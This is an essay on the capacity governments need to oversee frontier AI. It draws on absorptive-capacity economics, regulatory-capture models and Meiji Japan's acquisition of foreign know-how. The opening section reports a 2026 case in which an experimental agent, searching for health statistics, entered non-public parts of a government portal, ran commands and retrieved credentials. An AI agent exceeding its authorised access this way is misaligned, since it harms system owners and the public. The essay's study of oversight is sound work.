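# The government capacity needed to oversee frontier AI

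## What oversight of frontier AI asks of a government

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that a company has trained but not released. A few companies, the developers, build these models and understand them better than any official does. In government oversight of frontier AI, public authorities try to find out what the models can do, monitor how developers handle them, and intervene where the public is at risk. Several governments have set up specialist bodies for this work since 2023. Developers hold most of the information officials would want, and an authority that sees only what a developer chooses to send is in practice trusting the developer.

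A 2026 case in Australia helps show how much a government must be able to do for itself. The Australian government has since released much of the correspondence.

### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's national health insurance system, Medicare, publishes Medicare statistics on a public website. In June 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, according to its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The model was working as an agent, taking its own actions on the live internet to complete a task. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), citing that apology, reports that the task was to research government spending per person on medicines for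 skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble locating the figure. It found a way into non-public parts of the statistics service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

Most of the dates come from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts in order. The agent got into the portal at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing past runs after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm, in July. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.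 Staff there checked the inbox once a day and began work on the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September. By Tuesday 15 September they had confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, specialists who attack a system to find its weak points. The national cyber security centre heard about the incident the same day, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

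83 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and it knew for at least 29 days before the email was sent. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thought it better to inform people early with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

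Australia was responsible for the delay after 10 September. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting repeated in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The agency had been slow to act on incidents before. Of the 165 data breaches it reported to the privacy regulator over seven years, it had known about 117 for 50 days or more before reporting them, according to an audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) describes an earlier national audit that rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective".

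Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. That is probably right given how things stood, but officials could have found some of the evidence themselves. The server belonged to the government, and the agent had left a small test file on it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public web records to show that agents it linked to OpenAI had been probing another Australian government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, in May and June. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes that analysis, which needed no privileged access to the company. A government team with the same skills and enough time could have done similar work. But officials could not have learned from outside what task the agent was on, which safeguards it lacked, or how many other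 systems it had entered, because those facts were in OpenAI's records.

### Four tests of meaningful oversight

The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other parts of a system. The company's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, and iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* also noted the change. The investigation was most likely still going on when the email went out. But an agency that relied on the email might have left exposed passwords in use for another 18 days. A government therefore needs to be able to **check a developer's claim**. Services Australia could check part of the email because its own staff reproduced the flaw within two working days. To check what the model had taken, they would have needed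 good records from their own server or the agent's logs from OpenAI.

Omissions are harder to notice, because there is no statement to test. OpenAI's first email was about one portal. Its September statement covered four public bodies, and by the October hearing the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company's review of past testing goes back to November 2025, so it cannot show what happened before then. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the same hearing that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. Its head of safeguards added that it would have reported any such breach within days. Both statements may well be true, but an official who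 wanted to be sure would need access to Anthropic's records, or monitoring of government servers good enough to detect an agent that nobody had reported.

Australia also had to **reach its own judgement** of what had happened, which took people who could read both the server's records and the agent's. Albanese described unauthorised access by an agent that had worked its way around repeated refusals. Martin then found archived code from the portal that directed visitors to an entry point with no login, which suggested that the agent might only have gone where the site sent it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubted that the word "hack" applied in its normal sense. OpenAI's statement three days later, which described commands, credentials and written files, makes that innocent explanation hard to fully sustain, although the lack of a login may still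 explain how the agent got in. The public record was thin, as neither the company nor the government had released the agent's activity logs at the time of the dispute. The government needed an answer because it was already asking whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

A correct judgement changes little unless officials can act on it. When OpenAI held back news of its Medicare breach for a month, Australia had no reporting regime specific to AI incidents. The government was still considering one in October, and OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome it. On 10 November the government announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that companies would face "significant penalties" for breaching mandatory safety and security duties, refusing independent checks of a model,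 or failing to notify the government rapidly of a cyber incident. The government expects to legislate in 2027. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

An authority can pass some of these tests and fail others. A laboratory may have excellent testers but no power to stop anything, and a regulator may be able to impose large fines but have nobody who can tell when to do so.

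### What capacity means

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A town council that bans parking on a street but employs no wardens lacks the capacity to enforce the ban. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised this point about the November plan, which gives the job of assessing models to the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department. The society's chief executive asked where the people to do this work would come from and how anyone would know they were capable of it.

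Absorptive capacity is a narrower idea, and perhaps a more important one for frontier AI. It is an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced outside it, which depends on what the organisation already knows. Services Australia's security staff could confirm a flaw from OpenAI's short email because they already understood servers and how people attack them. Fewer people at the agency could probably have used a memo on why a model trained to look up statistics had started breaking into websites.

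Information dependence means that a regulator can learn about the industry it oversees only from that industry. Even if companies don't lie, the regulator can miss a good deal and will find it hard to think of the right questions. The Transluce work showed that Australia's dependence was not total, but the government was not using any other source during the 29 days when OpenAI knew of the breach and had not reported it.

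People also speak of governments "absorbing" AI, which can mean either understanding the technology well enough to govern it or using it in government work, for instance to answer letters, write software or look for weaknesses in the state's own computer systems. A tax office might use an AI model every day without anyone on its staff knowing how the model behaves without its safeguards, and a small team of government scientists might know the models very well while the departments around it hardly use them.

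iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* covers a 2026 security advisory from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, which told agencies that they could stay protected without the most advanced models and should repair long-neglected basics first. In October researchers outside government used AI to find serious flaws in a popular programming language, and several government websites went offline for urgent repairs. The next month the minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, said that the government needed to be able to use the technology to find vulnerabilities before others did. That aim is compatible with the advisory, since agencies can fix basic problems, such as an inbox left unread for a day and a half, before they choose a model.

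Overseeing frontier AI depends most on a government's ability to understand AI, but understanding it may come to require using it. OpenAI said publicly that its review of past incidents covered around 50 petabytes of data, ran on about 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than US$500,000 a day, and that its own AI models helped read the data. No team of officials could check a review of that size by hand.

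### The bodies in question, and where the evidence comes from

Three public bodies appear in most accounts of this work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models and answers to ministers through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so it tests what developers agree to show it. CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. No statute lets it block a model, and it relies largely on agreements with developers. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers, with powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines.

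None of the three existed before 2023, so they are too recent to show whether an approach works. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from older cases. In the nineteenth century, several governments wanted railways, warships and telegraphs when the people who understood them were mostly foreigners, often employed by the firms selling them. Some of those governments learned enough to judge what they were buying and eventually to do without the sellers, while others stayed dependent on them. Historians can compare what the two groups did beforehand, which nobody can yet do for AI.

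Regulators of other industries can be studied through internal documents of a kind that the AI bodies cannot offer. Officials who oversee aircraft makers or banks also face companies that know more than they do, and after a disaster an inquiry can often compel both sides to hand over their documents. These show what the regulator knew, what it could have known and whom it believed. The evidence leans towards failure because inquiries rarely examine years in which nothing went wrong. Historical cases are also an imperfect guide because frontier models change within months and only a few companies make them. A steam engine stayed much the same for years while officials learned how it worked, and a government that disliked one supplier's terms could often go to another.

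## Why a regulator must already know something in order to learn

Two people can read the same technical document and learn very different amounts from it. In 1984, Anderson, Farrell and Sauers compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who already knew Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they better understood the programming concepts behind it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, cite the experiment as evidence that people take in new information by linking it to what they already know. They argue that the same is true of organisations, and that a firm that does no research of its own will learn little from other people's research.

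### Cohen and Levinthal's model

Economists had usually thought of research and development (R&D) as producing one thing, new knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assumed that firms also do research in order to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In symbols, a firm's knowledge z is

z = M + γ(θS + T)

Here M is the firm's own research and S is the research of other firms in its industry. A share θ (theta) of S leaks out, so θS is the part available to the firm. T is knowledge from outside the industry. The firm can use only a fraction γ (gamma) of θS and T combined, and γ rises with M. A firm that does more research therefore gains its own results and can also use more of what others have learned.

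On the older view, leaks of knowledge discouraged research, because a firm's competitors could profit from work it had paid for. Cohen and Levinthal accepted this but argued that leaks also encourage research. A firm can exploit its competitors' knowledge only through its own R&D, as Aghion and Jaravel put it in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. The more knowledge leaks, the more a firm gains from being able to use it, and in some industries this could outweigh the discouragement.

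The fraction γ also depends on how hard the knowledge is to learn. Knowledge is harder to learn when it is complex, builds on earlier findings, changes quickly, was produced for someone else's purposes, or isn't written down clearly. In a hard field γ is lower to begin with, but each extra unit of a firm's own research raises it more than in an easy field, where that research hardly affects what the firm can absorb. Frontier AI is hard to learn for nearly all these reasons. A government can make some knowledge easier to learn, as Japan did in the nineteenth century by translating foreign technical books, but it can't do much about the pace of the field.

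Cohen and Levinthal could not observe γ, so they tested what the model implies about spending. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal used US government data on 1,719 business units of 318 manufacturing firms for 1975 to 1977, and a survey that asked research lab managers which sciences mattered to their industry. They assumed that basic sciences such as physics and chemistry are harder for a firm to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because university scientists don't have the firm's problems in mind.

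The results mostly fitted the model. Firms spent a larger share of sales on research in industries where basic science mattered more (the coefficient was 0.189), while the coefficient for applied science was slightly negative (−0.080). Computer science was the exception among the applied fields, and its effect was close to that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that it was costly to follow because it had moved so quickly. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was higher where more knowledge leaked to competitors, as the model allows, though this result fell just short of significance under one of their statistical methods.

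This is decent evidence that firms behave as if they must do research in order to learn. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because the data measure firms' spending rather than their understanding.

### A regulator in the model

For a regulator, M is its own research, such as testing models and studying how developers train them. S is what the developers know, and θ is the share of it that they disclose. The numbers below are invented, and T is zero to keep the sums short.

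| Invented case | M | γ | θ | S | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little expertise, some disclosure | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Little expertise, twice the disclosure | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Little expertise, full disclosure | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 1,000 | 21 |
| More expertise, original disclosure | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 25 |

In the first case, the developers disclose 100 units of knowledge and the regulator absorbs 2, which brings its total to 3 with the 1 unit from its own research. Doubling disclosure raises the total to 5. If the regulator instead does five times as much research and can absorb a fifth of what it receives, it ends up with 25 units, although the developers still disclose only 100. Of the 22 units it gains, 4 come from its own research and 18 from absorbing more of what the developers disclose. It even knows slightly more than an ignorant regulator would if the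 developers disclosed everything.

The last comparison depends on the generous assumption that γ rises tenfold when research rises fivefold. If γ rose only in proportion, to 0.1, the regulator would reach 15. That is still three times what doubled disclosure achieves, but less than full disclosure would give. γ could jump if learning has a threshold. Cohen and Levinthal cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who found that when learners stop practising one type of problem before they have mastered it, little of the skill carries over to the next. A regulator with two or three people who each know a little about AI may be in that position.

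The model applies only partly to regulators. The link between what people know and what they can learn comes from research on individuals, and officials presumably learn in the same way as engineers. But regulators lack the profit motive. A firm that learns more can earn more, whereas a regulator depends on a budget from politicians who may see no return on it. Cohen and Levinthal's statistics are about that motive, so they offer little evidence on whether governments will invest in learning.

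A developer also chooses much of what it tells a regulator and can leave out whatever is unwelcome, whereas competitors pick up knowledge that the developer would have preferred to keep to itself. The formula counts everything absorbed as a gain and has no term for information that misleads. In this respect a regulator needs prior knowledge even more than a competing firm does. But it doesn't have to build a rival product, and judging a safety test may take less knowledge than training the model.

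The knowledge also has to reach the people who make decisions. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", staff who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues. Gatekeepers are of limited use if their colleagues know too little to understand the explanation. When a field is changing fast and nobody can predict which part of the organisation will need new information, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a wider range of staff to outside developments. In the Medicare case, the news was slow to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute. Bringing in outside experts only partly helps, because they need time to learn how the organisation works and what it needs.

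### Why waiting makes it harder

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can end up shut out of it, even if each choice it makes is sensible. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout." Without some knowledge of the field, the firm doesn't see why a new development matters, so it sees no reason to start investing. If it notices later, catching up costs more because it lacks the earlier knowledge on which the new work builds.

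They also expect organisations with little absorptive capacity to look for something new only after they have visibly failed. Australia's plan for a dedicated AI regulator, which followed the Medicare breach, fits this pattern, though the country already had some capacity in its AI Safety Institute.

More information from outside may not break the cycle. Aghion and Jaravel argue that when a country's absorptive capacity is low enough, growth in the world's knowledge may not strengthen the private incentive to catch up. They therefore see a role for public policy, for example in education and research. For a regulator, that policy would have to come from the government that funds it. But lockout is only a risk. Britain and the United States had no public body for testing frontier models before 2023, and both built one within a few years.

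### When the agency can learn only from the firm

A regulator in the position Cohen and Levinthal describe can at least choose to do more research. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, asked what happens when an agency finds it very difficult to build its own expertise. His model, in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), has a legislature, an agency and a firm, which can also represent a whole industry.

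The legislature decides whether to give the agency the power to regulate. The firm knows what effects different policies would have, but the agency does not. The firm also makes some effort to regulate itself, at some cost. The agency can learn about the effects of policy only by monitoring that effort, so when it regulates, it relies on what it has seen the firm do.

McCarty's main result is that outcomes move towards what the firm prefers as policy becomes more complex. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how complexity alone can have this effect. Suppose that on a scale of strictness the agency wants an outcome of 0 and the firm wants 6, and that the agency's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0. If the agency accepts the firm's existing practice, it loses 36. If it writes its own rule without fully understanding the consequences, the outcome will miss the target.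 In a simple field the rule might miss by 4, a loss of 16, so the agency does better to write it. In a complex field the rule might miss by 8, a loss of 64, so the agency does better to accept the firm's practice, even though its own goal hasn't changed and nobody has bribed or persuaded it.

The second result is that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's preferences differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the investment against it. For example, a developer might find a reliable way to measure whether its models can help someone make a weapon. An agency that wanted stricter limits could then write a rule based on that measurement. A developer that expects this may put less work into measuring, which leaves it with weaker safeguards and the agency with less to learn from.

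The legislature therefore faces a trade-off when it chooses an agency. One that sympathises with the firm will see more of its work but demand less of the firm, while a more demanding agency will see less. The severity of this trade-off depends on McCarty's assumptions that the firm holds the knowledge and that the agency has no other way to learn. An agency that could run its own tests would write rules that came closer to their intended effect, and would have less reason to accept the firm's existing practice.

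Regulatory capture occurs when regulation puts the interests of the regulated industry ahead of the public's. It can result from favours or from officials' hopes of a job in the industry, but also from an agency's failure to understand what it is told. Hakenes and Schnabel, in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, model banks that look for arguments against tighter regulation. Weak banks, which the regulator most wants to restrain, have more trouble finding good arguments, so a regulator that understood the arguments could partly infer which banks were weak. But a sophisticated bank can easily produce an argument too complex for the regulator to follow. The regulator doesn't want to look incompetent by admitting this, so it accepts the argument, and weak banks escape the rules they need. The model suggests that a regulator needs enough standing to admit when it hasn't understood, which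 is probably easier for officials who usually do understand.

### Why weak agencies stay weak

McCarty's earlier chapter, *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), describes the choice that reformers faced after the financial crisis of 2007. Some wanted to restructure finance by breaking up large banks and restricting risky products. Opponents of intervention thought that the government should at most stop taxpayers paying for failed firms. The middle position, which appears to have won in the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, was to leave the basic structure of finance alone and give regulators more capacity and stronger powers. This works only if regulators become more capable. Breaking up a bank or banning a product requires less continuing judgement from them, so simple rules can sometimes replace expertise.

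Politicians may have little reason to make officials more capable. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, found that low capacity weakens an official's incentive to comply with the law. The official in their model has her own policy preferences, and what she achieves can differ from what she intended. A capable official can stay just within the law while getting close to what she wants. A less capable one has less control over the result, so to be safe she would have to aim much further from what she wants, and she might break the law anyway. If her capacity is low enough, she stops trying to comply.

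This makes it harder for politicians to get what they want by passing a law, and standard principles in the theory of delegation no longer hold. Huber and McCarty found that politicians in this position are also trapped, because they have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or other institutions, such as courts, that successful policy depends on.

They studied whole political systems with weak bureaucracies, and the United States, Britain and the EU are not obviously among them. But a capable state can contain an agency that is weak in one field. If a legislature gives such an agency broad duties over frontier AI but no specialists, its officials may reasonably concentrate on the work they know they can do, such as checking that a developer has filed its paperwork on time.

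### The case for staying close to industry

Some scholars think regulators learn a lot from industry, and that the usual fear of industry influence overlooks this. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that companies often hold information no one else has, and that they give it more readily to a regulator they trust. A company forced to hand it over can bury the useful facts under a mass of other material. A regulator with too few staff may get very little done without the industry's cooperation.

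Reiss's main example is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had about 4,000 inspectors for all the country's aircraft. Since 1975 it has run programmes in which airlines and their staff voluntarily report safety problems. In return, it waives penalties, except in narrow cases such as criminal behaviour. Between 1990 and 2009 it made agreements with 73 airlines. One scholar estimated that the programmes had produced about 900,000 reports, and he also found a connection between the reports and the FAA's later safety orders. Fatal accidents had become very rare, though Reiss accepts that she can't show voluntary reporting was the cause.

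Close ties with industry led to a serious failure at the same agency. An inspector had apparently warned of fatigue cracks in Southwest Airlines planes as early as 2003, but the FAA did not act because its principal maintenance inspector for the airline was so close to the airline's managers. FAA staff let the airline fly problem aircraft and even warned it of inspections. Reiss accepts that trust can stop a regulator from checking what it is told. Closeness is both most useful and most dangerous where only the industry has the information, so she wants somebody outside to watch the regulator. She expects better results when an industry's failures have visible victims, complying is not too expensive, and the regulator can credibly threaten penalties.

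Tai, in *Harnessing Industry Influence* (2016), agrees that regulators need what industry knows but gives a different account of how they get it. Information is expensive to produce, and a firm will pay for it if that might change the outcome. The firm has little reason to do so when the regulator already agrees with it. Tai therefore suggests starting with a policy stricter than the public wants and letting the industry argue it back towards the middle. He names Reiss and McCarty among those who expect a regulator to learn less when its position is further from the industry's, and notes that they treat the regulator's position as fixed.

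He offers three cases. In the first, Wall Street regarded the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, as an opponent. But after the Dodd-Frank Act the commission held more than 2,200 meetings in three years, about three-quarters of them with financial firms present. It met with such firms over four times as often as the Treasury and the Federal Reserve did. In the second, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, took 33 pages to explain a 2004 rule that large securities firms welcomed, and 221 pages, with many references to firms' comments, to explain a 2014 rule on money market funds that the industry had resisted.

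Meetings and pages are poor measures of knowledge. The derivatives regulator also had sixty new rules to write, which would have required many meetings whoever was chairman. The third case is better evidence. In 1984 the US Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to write rules for disposing of hazardous waste on land, and provided that such disposal would be banned outright if the agency missed its deadlines. The agency met every deadline. A witness told Congress that companies had produced more data on treating waste, and produced it faster, than the agency could otherwise have achieved. He ran a trade group for waste treatment, which stood to gain from limits on dumping, but he was describing actual data.

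Tai worries less than Reiss about companies misleading a regulator, because lobbyists need a reputation for honesty and officials can scrutinise what they hear. In one example he mentions, the industry deliberately did not raise a problem with leaking equipment during talks over an environmental rule, and an official at the agency knew it was avoiding the subject. An official who knew less about the industry would probably not have noticed.

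### Which account fits frontier AI

McCarty's assumption that an agency can learn only by watching the firm is too strong for AI models that are already on sale. Anyone with the skill can test those models, and Transluce used public web records to trace agents it linked to OpenAI. The assumption is much closer to the truth for unreleased models, training methods and problems inside companies. A government that depends on developers for this information should expect its rules to drift towards the developers' own practice, and it may not notice when they do.

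Reiss's account describes current arrangements in Britain and the United States fairly well. AISI and CAISI rely largely on developers' consent, which a developer that felt mistreated could withdraw. But the conditions that made closeness useful in aviation are mostly weak or missing. Pilots share the danger when an airline neglects safety, whereas the harm from a frontier model is likely to fall on outsiders, as it did in Australia. Holding back a model while competitors release theirs can be very expensive. Neither body can credibly threaten a penalty. The FAA could also use 900,000 reports because it already knew a lot about aircraft.

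Tai's argument applies only where the government makes a decision that the developer wants to influence. Developers have more reason to bring evidence to the EU AI Office, which has enforcement powers, than to a testing body with no say over releases. The Australian case gives Tai's view some support. OpenAI disclosed most of the intrusions only after the matter became public, but its own investigation had also advanced by then, so the disclosures can't be attributed to pressure alone. Closeness probably explains most of the access that AISI and CAISSI have now, but Tai's view seems the better guide to how a government could get more.

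Both approaches aim to make companies disclose more, which means raising θ in the formula. In the invented example, if disclosure doubled, the regulator that could absorb a fiftieth of what it received would gain 2 units, while the one that could absorb a fifth would gain 20 from the same documents.

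## How Japan acquired foreign technical knowledge

American warships entered Edo harbour in 1853, and by 1858 Western governments had pushed Japan into unequal trade treaties. In 1854 the Americans brought a working locomotive, a telegraph and cameras to demonstrate technology that Japan lacked. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, used a historical dictionary that gives each Japanese word's first known appearance, and found that writers coined new words no faster in the decade after the demonstration than before it. Many Japanese people were literate, but hardly any could read a Western engineering manual.

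In 1868 a group of nobles overthrew the shogunate, the military government that had ruled since the 1600s, and took power in the name of Emperor Meiji. The new rulers had watched Britain defeat China in the First Opium War and feared that Japan would be next. One of their first public promises was to seek knowledge throughout the world. They sent officials and students abroad, hired foreigners to work in Japan, and paid for dictionaries and translations. In 1883 about 80% of Japan's exports were still primary products such as raw silk and tea. By 1896 the share of manufactured goods had tripled to around 60%, a bigger shift than in any other region for which Juhász and colleagues had data.

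### Study missions

The best-known mission left Yokohama in late 1871 under Iwakura Tomomi, one of the most senior men in the government. About a hundred people went, including several national leaders, their staff, and students who would stay abroad. They toured the United States and Europe until 1873. They had hoped to revise the treaties, but talks in Washington convinced them that Japan was not ready, according to *Early Meiji Japan and Public History* (Austin and Best, 2022). Instead, they recorded how Western governments, factories, farms and schools worked. Study trips took at most 0.2% of the government's annual spending in the 1870s, but the long absence of so many leaders was also a burden on a new government.

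The travellers came home with a better idea of how far behind Japan was. Amatsu, in *The Learning Process for State Leaders and the Ministry of Industry*, reports that they believed Britain had industrialised only about fifty years earlier, and Prussia and Russia thirty to forty years earlier. Japan could therefore hope to catch up. They also concluded that Western military strength rested on economic strength. Some travellers brought back more specific knowledge. Tanaka Fujimaro, who had studied school systems in several countries, returned in March 1873 to carry out reforms at the Ministry of Education.

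But the missions did not teach officials how to run a factory. Leaders who had admired Western industry tried to copy it, and most of the state's factories lost money. Around 1877 the government bought equipment for a series of cotton mills with 2,000 spindles each. The mills were too small to be efficient, their reliance on water power put them far from their customers, and they had too few technicians to maintain the machines. Private investors learned from these mistakes when they founded the Osaka Cotton Spinning Company in 1882, which did well and soon had imitators. Amatsu thinks the leaders' enthusiasm for industry exceeded their understanding of it for more than a decade. Similarly, an official who tours a developer's offices today could easily come away impressed and better informed about what matters, but still unable to judge the work.

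### Foreign experts on the state's payroll

A purchasing agent for the shogunate had advised bringing home a foreign instructor, whom he called a "live machine", along with each actual machine. The Meiji government did this on a large scale. According to Juhász and colleagues, it hired 2,400 foreigners, who gave 9,506 person-years of training. More than half of that time went to education or to the ministries that oversaw transport, telegraphs, gas, water and similar networks. Uemura (2008), in *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan's Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, traced 2,690 individuals up to 1890, but nearly two-fifths of them worked for private employers.

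The Ministry of Industry (also called the Ministry of Public Works) was the largest government employer of foreigners. It existed from 1870 to 1885 and ran railways, mines, telegraphs, lighthouses and shipyards. Uemura traced about 673 foreigners there, of whom 72.5% were British, and found that they stayed 3.4 years on average. He classified only about 16% of the ministry's Western staff as engineers and about half as skilled workers, who had learned a particular step of production by watching and doing it. Much of what Japan paid for was therefore tacit knowledge, which its owner cannot fully put into words. For example, a master spinner can show an apprentice how to handle the thread but could not fully describe the technique in writing.

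Foreigners' salaries made up about 2% of all government spending in 1876 and two-thirds of the budget of the public works ministry, which was responsible for industrialising Japan, in 1879, according to figures that Juhász and colleagues cite. Austin and Best put the share at three-fifths by 1879, for 130 foreigners at what they call the Ministry of Mines, which is almost certainly the public works ministry.

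The government hired foreigners as trainers and expected Japanese staff to take over their jobs as soon as practical, because it had seen what happened to Asian countries that came to depend on Europeans. In 1871 it founded an engineering school, later the Imperial College of Engineering, mainly to supply the ministry with engineers. Henry Dyer, a young Scottish engineer, ran the college. Students learned in English from standard British manuals and spent long internships in mines and companies. Graduates who had held government scholarships had to work for the ministry for at least seven years.

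Amatsu counts 153 foreign advisers in the government in 1872, 221 in 1876 and 93 in 1880, with 50 to 60% of them at the Ministry of Industry. That implies around 50 at the ministry in 1880, far fewer than the 130 that Austin and Best report for 1879, so the two counts probably cover different kinds of employee. The college's first graduates did not arrive until towards the end of the 1870s, too late to explain most of the steep fall after 1876. The government was running short of money, and Japanese workers had presumably taken over some jobs that they had learned on site.

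Uemura's figures on occupations roughly show the order in which Japan replaced its foreign employees. The share who were skilled workers fell from about 1880 onward, and engineers outnumbered skilled workers by 1883. Teachers were the largest group for most of the 1880s, and their share began to fall only after 1888. His sources miss many people after 1880, so the exact dates may be off. But the order makes sense, since a worker can learn one step of production in a few years, while a country needs a generation of graduates before it can staff its own university.

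A regulator that at first relies on AI developers for expertise is in a similar position to the Ministry of Industry in 1871. The ministry started training successors almost as soon as it started hiring foreigners, and it required them to stay. Even so, it waited most of a decade for its first graduates. If a regulator waited that long, the models its trainees had studied would no longer be in use by the time they finished. Japan also had the advantage of employing the foreigners itself, whereas an expert on loan from a developer still works for a company that cares what the regulator decides.

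### Dictionaries and translations

A hired engineer could teach only the people who worked with him, so an entrepreneur in a distant province needed codified knowledge, meaning practical knowledge written down in a form and language he could learn from. In the 1850s this was hard to supply because Japanese had no words for a railway, a steam engine or a telegraph. Translators could spell out the English words phonetically, but readers would still not know what the words meant. Translators also needed to agree on their terms, or readers would meet the same machine under several names.

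Soon after the American ships arrived, the shogunate set up the Institute of Barbarian Books to work on English–Japanese dictionaries. Its translators built new words from Chinese characters that every literate Japanese person knew. In 1866 the translator Fukuzawa Yukichi made *denshin*, "telegraph", from the characters for "electric" and "message". The institute printed only 200 copies of its first dictionary in 1862, and a much larger printing followed in 1866. A dictionary two to three times as big, with much technical vocabulary, appeared in 1871. The Japanese language typically gained about 100 new words a year before the 1860s, around 500 a year after the first dictionary, and more than 1,000 a year after the larger 1871 dictionary.

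Japan's first cotton mill illustrates how slow learning was without these tools. Ishikawa Masatatsu, the mill's technical adviser, read Dutch but not English. His employer, a feudal lord, had an English book on cotton spinning and sent it to Nagasaki, where translators took a year to put it into Dutch. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after Ishikawa began work for the lord.

Private publishers had little reason to pay for technical translations, because a competitor could paraphrase the result and sell it. The state paid instead. Juhász and colleagues looked up everyone they could identify who had translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885, and found that 74% were government employees. This is probably an underestimate, since biographical dictionaries don't list every job a person held. Translators had put only 8 Western technical books into Japanese in the three and a half centuries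 before 1860, but by 1900 the total was 608. The stock of technical books in Japanese, including original works, doubled every 44 years between 1600 and 1860 and about every eight years between 1870 and 1900. Some large cotton mills ran schools for their workers, with textbooks translated from the catalogues and instructions of Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machines.

Japan also needed people who could read the books. The government made elementary school compulsory in 1872, against the wishes of many parents, and by 1890 about 91% of boys and 72% of girls were enrolled. Science took up at least 40% of class time. A land tax introduced in 1873 paid for much of the programme, and by 1884 Japan was collecting about eight times as much tax per head as Qing China.

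### Measuring the effect of the books

Juhász and colleagues then examined whether technical books changed what countries could produce. They first used library catalogues to count books on agriculture, applied science, commerce, industry and technology in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic, and Japanese had no more than most other languages outside Europe. But Japan's National Diet Library had 706 technical books from before 1880 and 2,823 by 1890. The 1890 figure was higher than the 1870 count for any European language except English and French.

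Some industries had more to gain from this reading than others. The Industrial Revolution had transformed cotton spinning, for example, but had done little for charcoal burning. Juhász and colleagues measured this difference, which they called British Patent Relevance, by comparing the wording of 460 English-language technical books, mostly from the mid-nineteenth century, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If an industry's manuals used the same vocabulary as the patents, the new inventions were probably relevant to it.

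The comparison uses cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two texts are. Each text becomes a list of numbers that record how often each word or two-word phrase appears, with less weight on words that are common everywhere. For two lists A and B,

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

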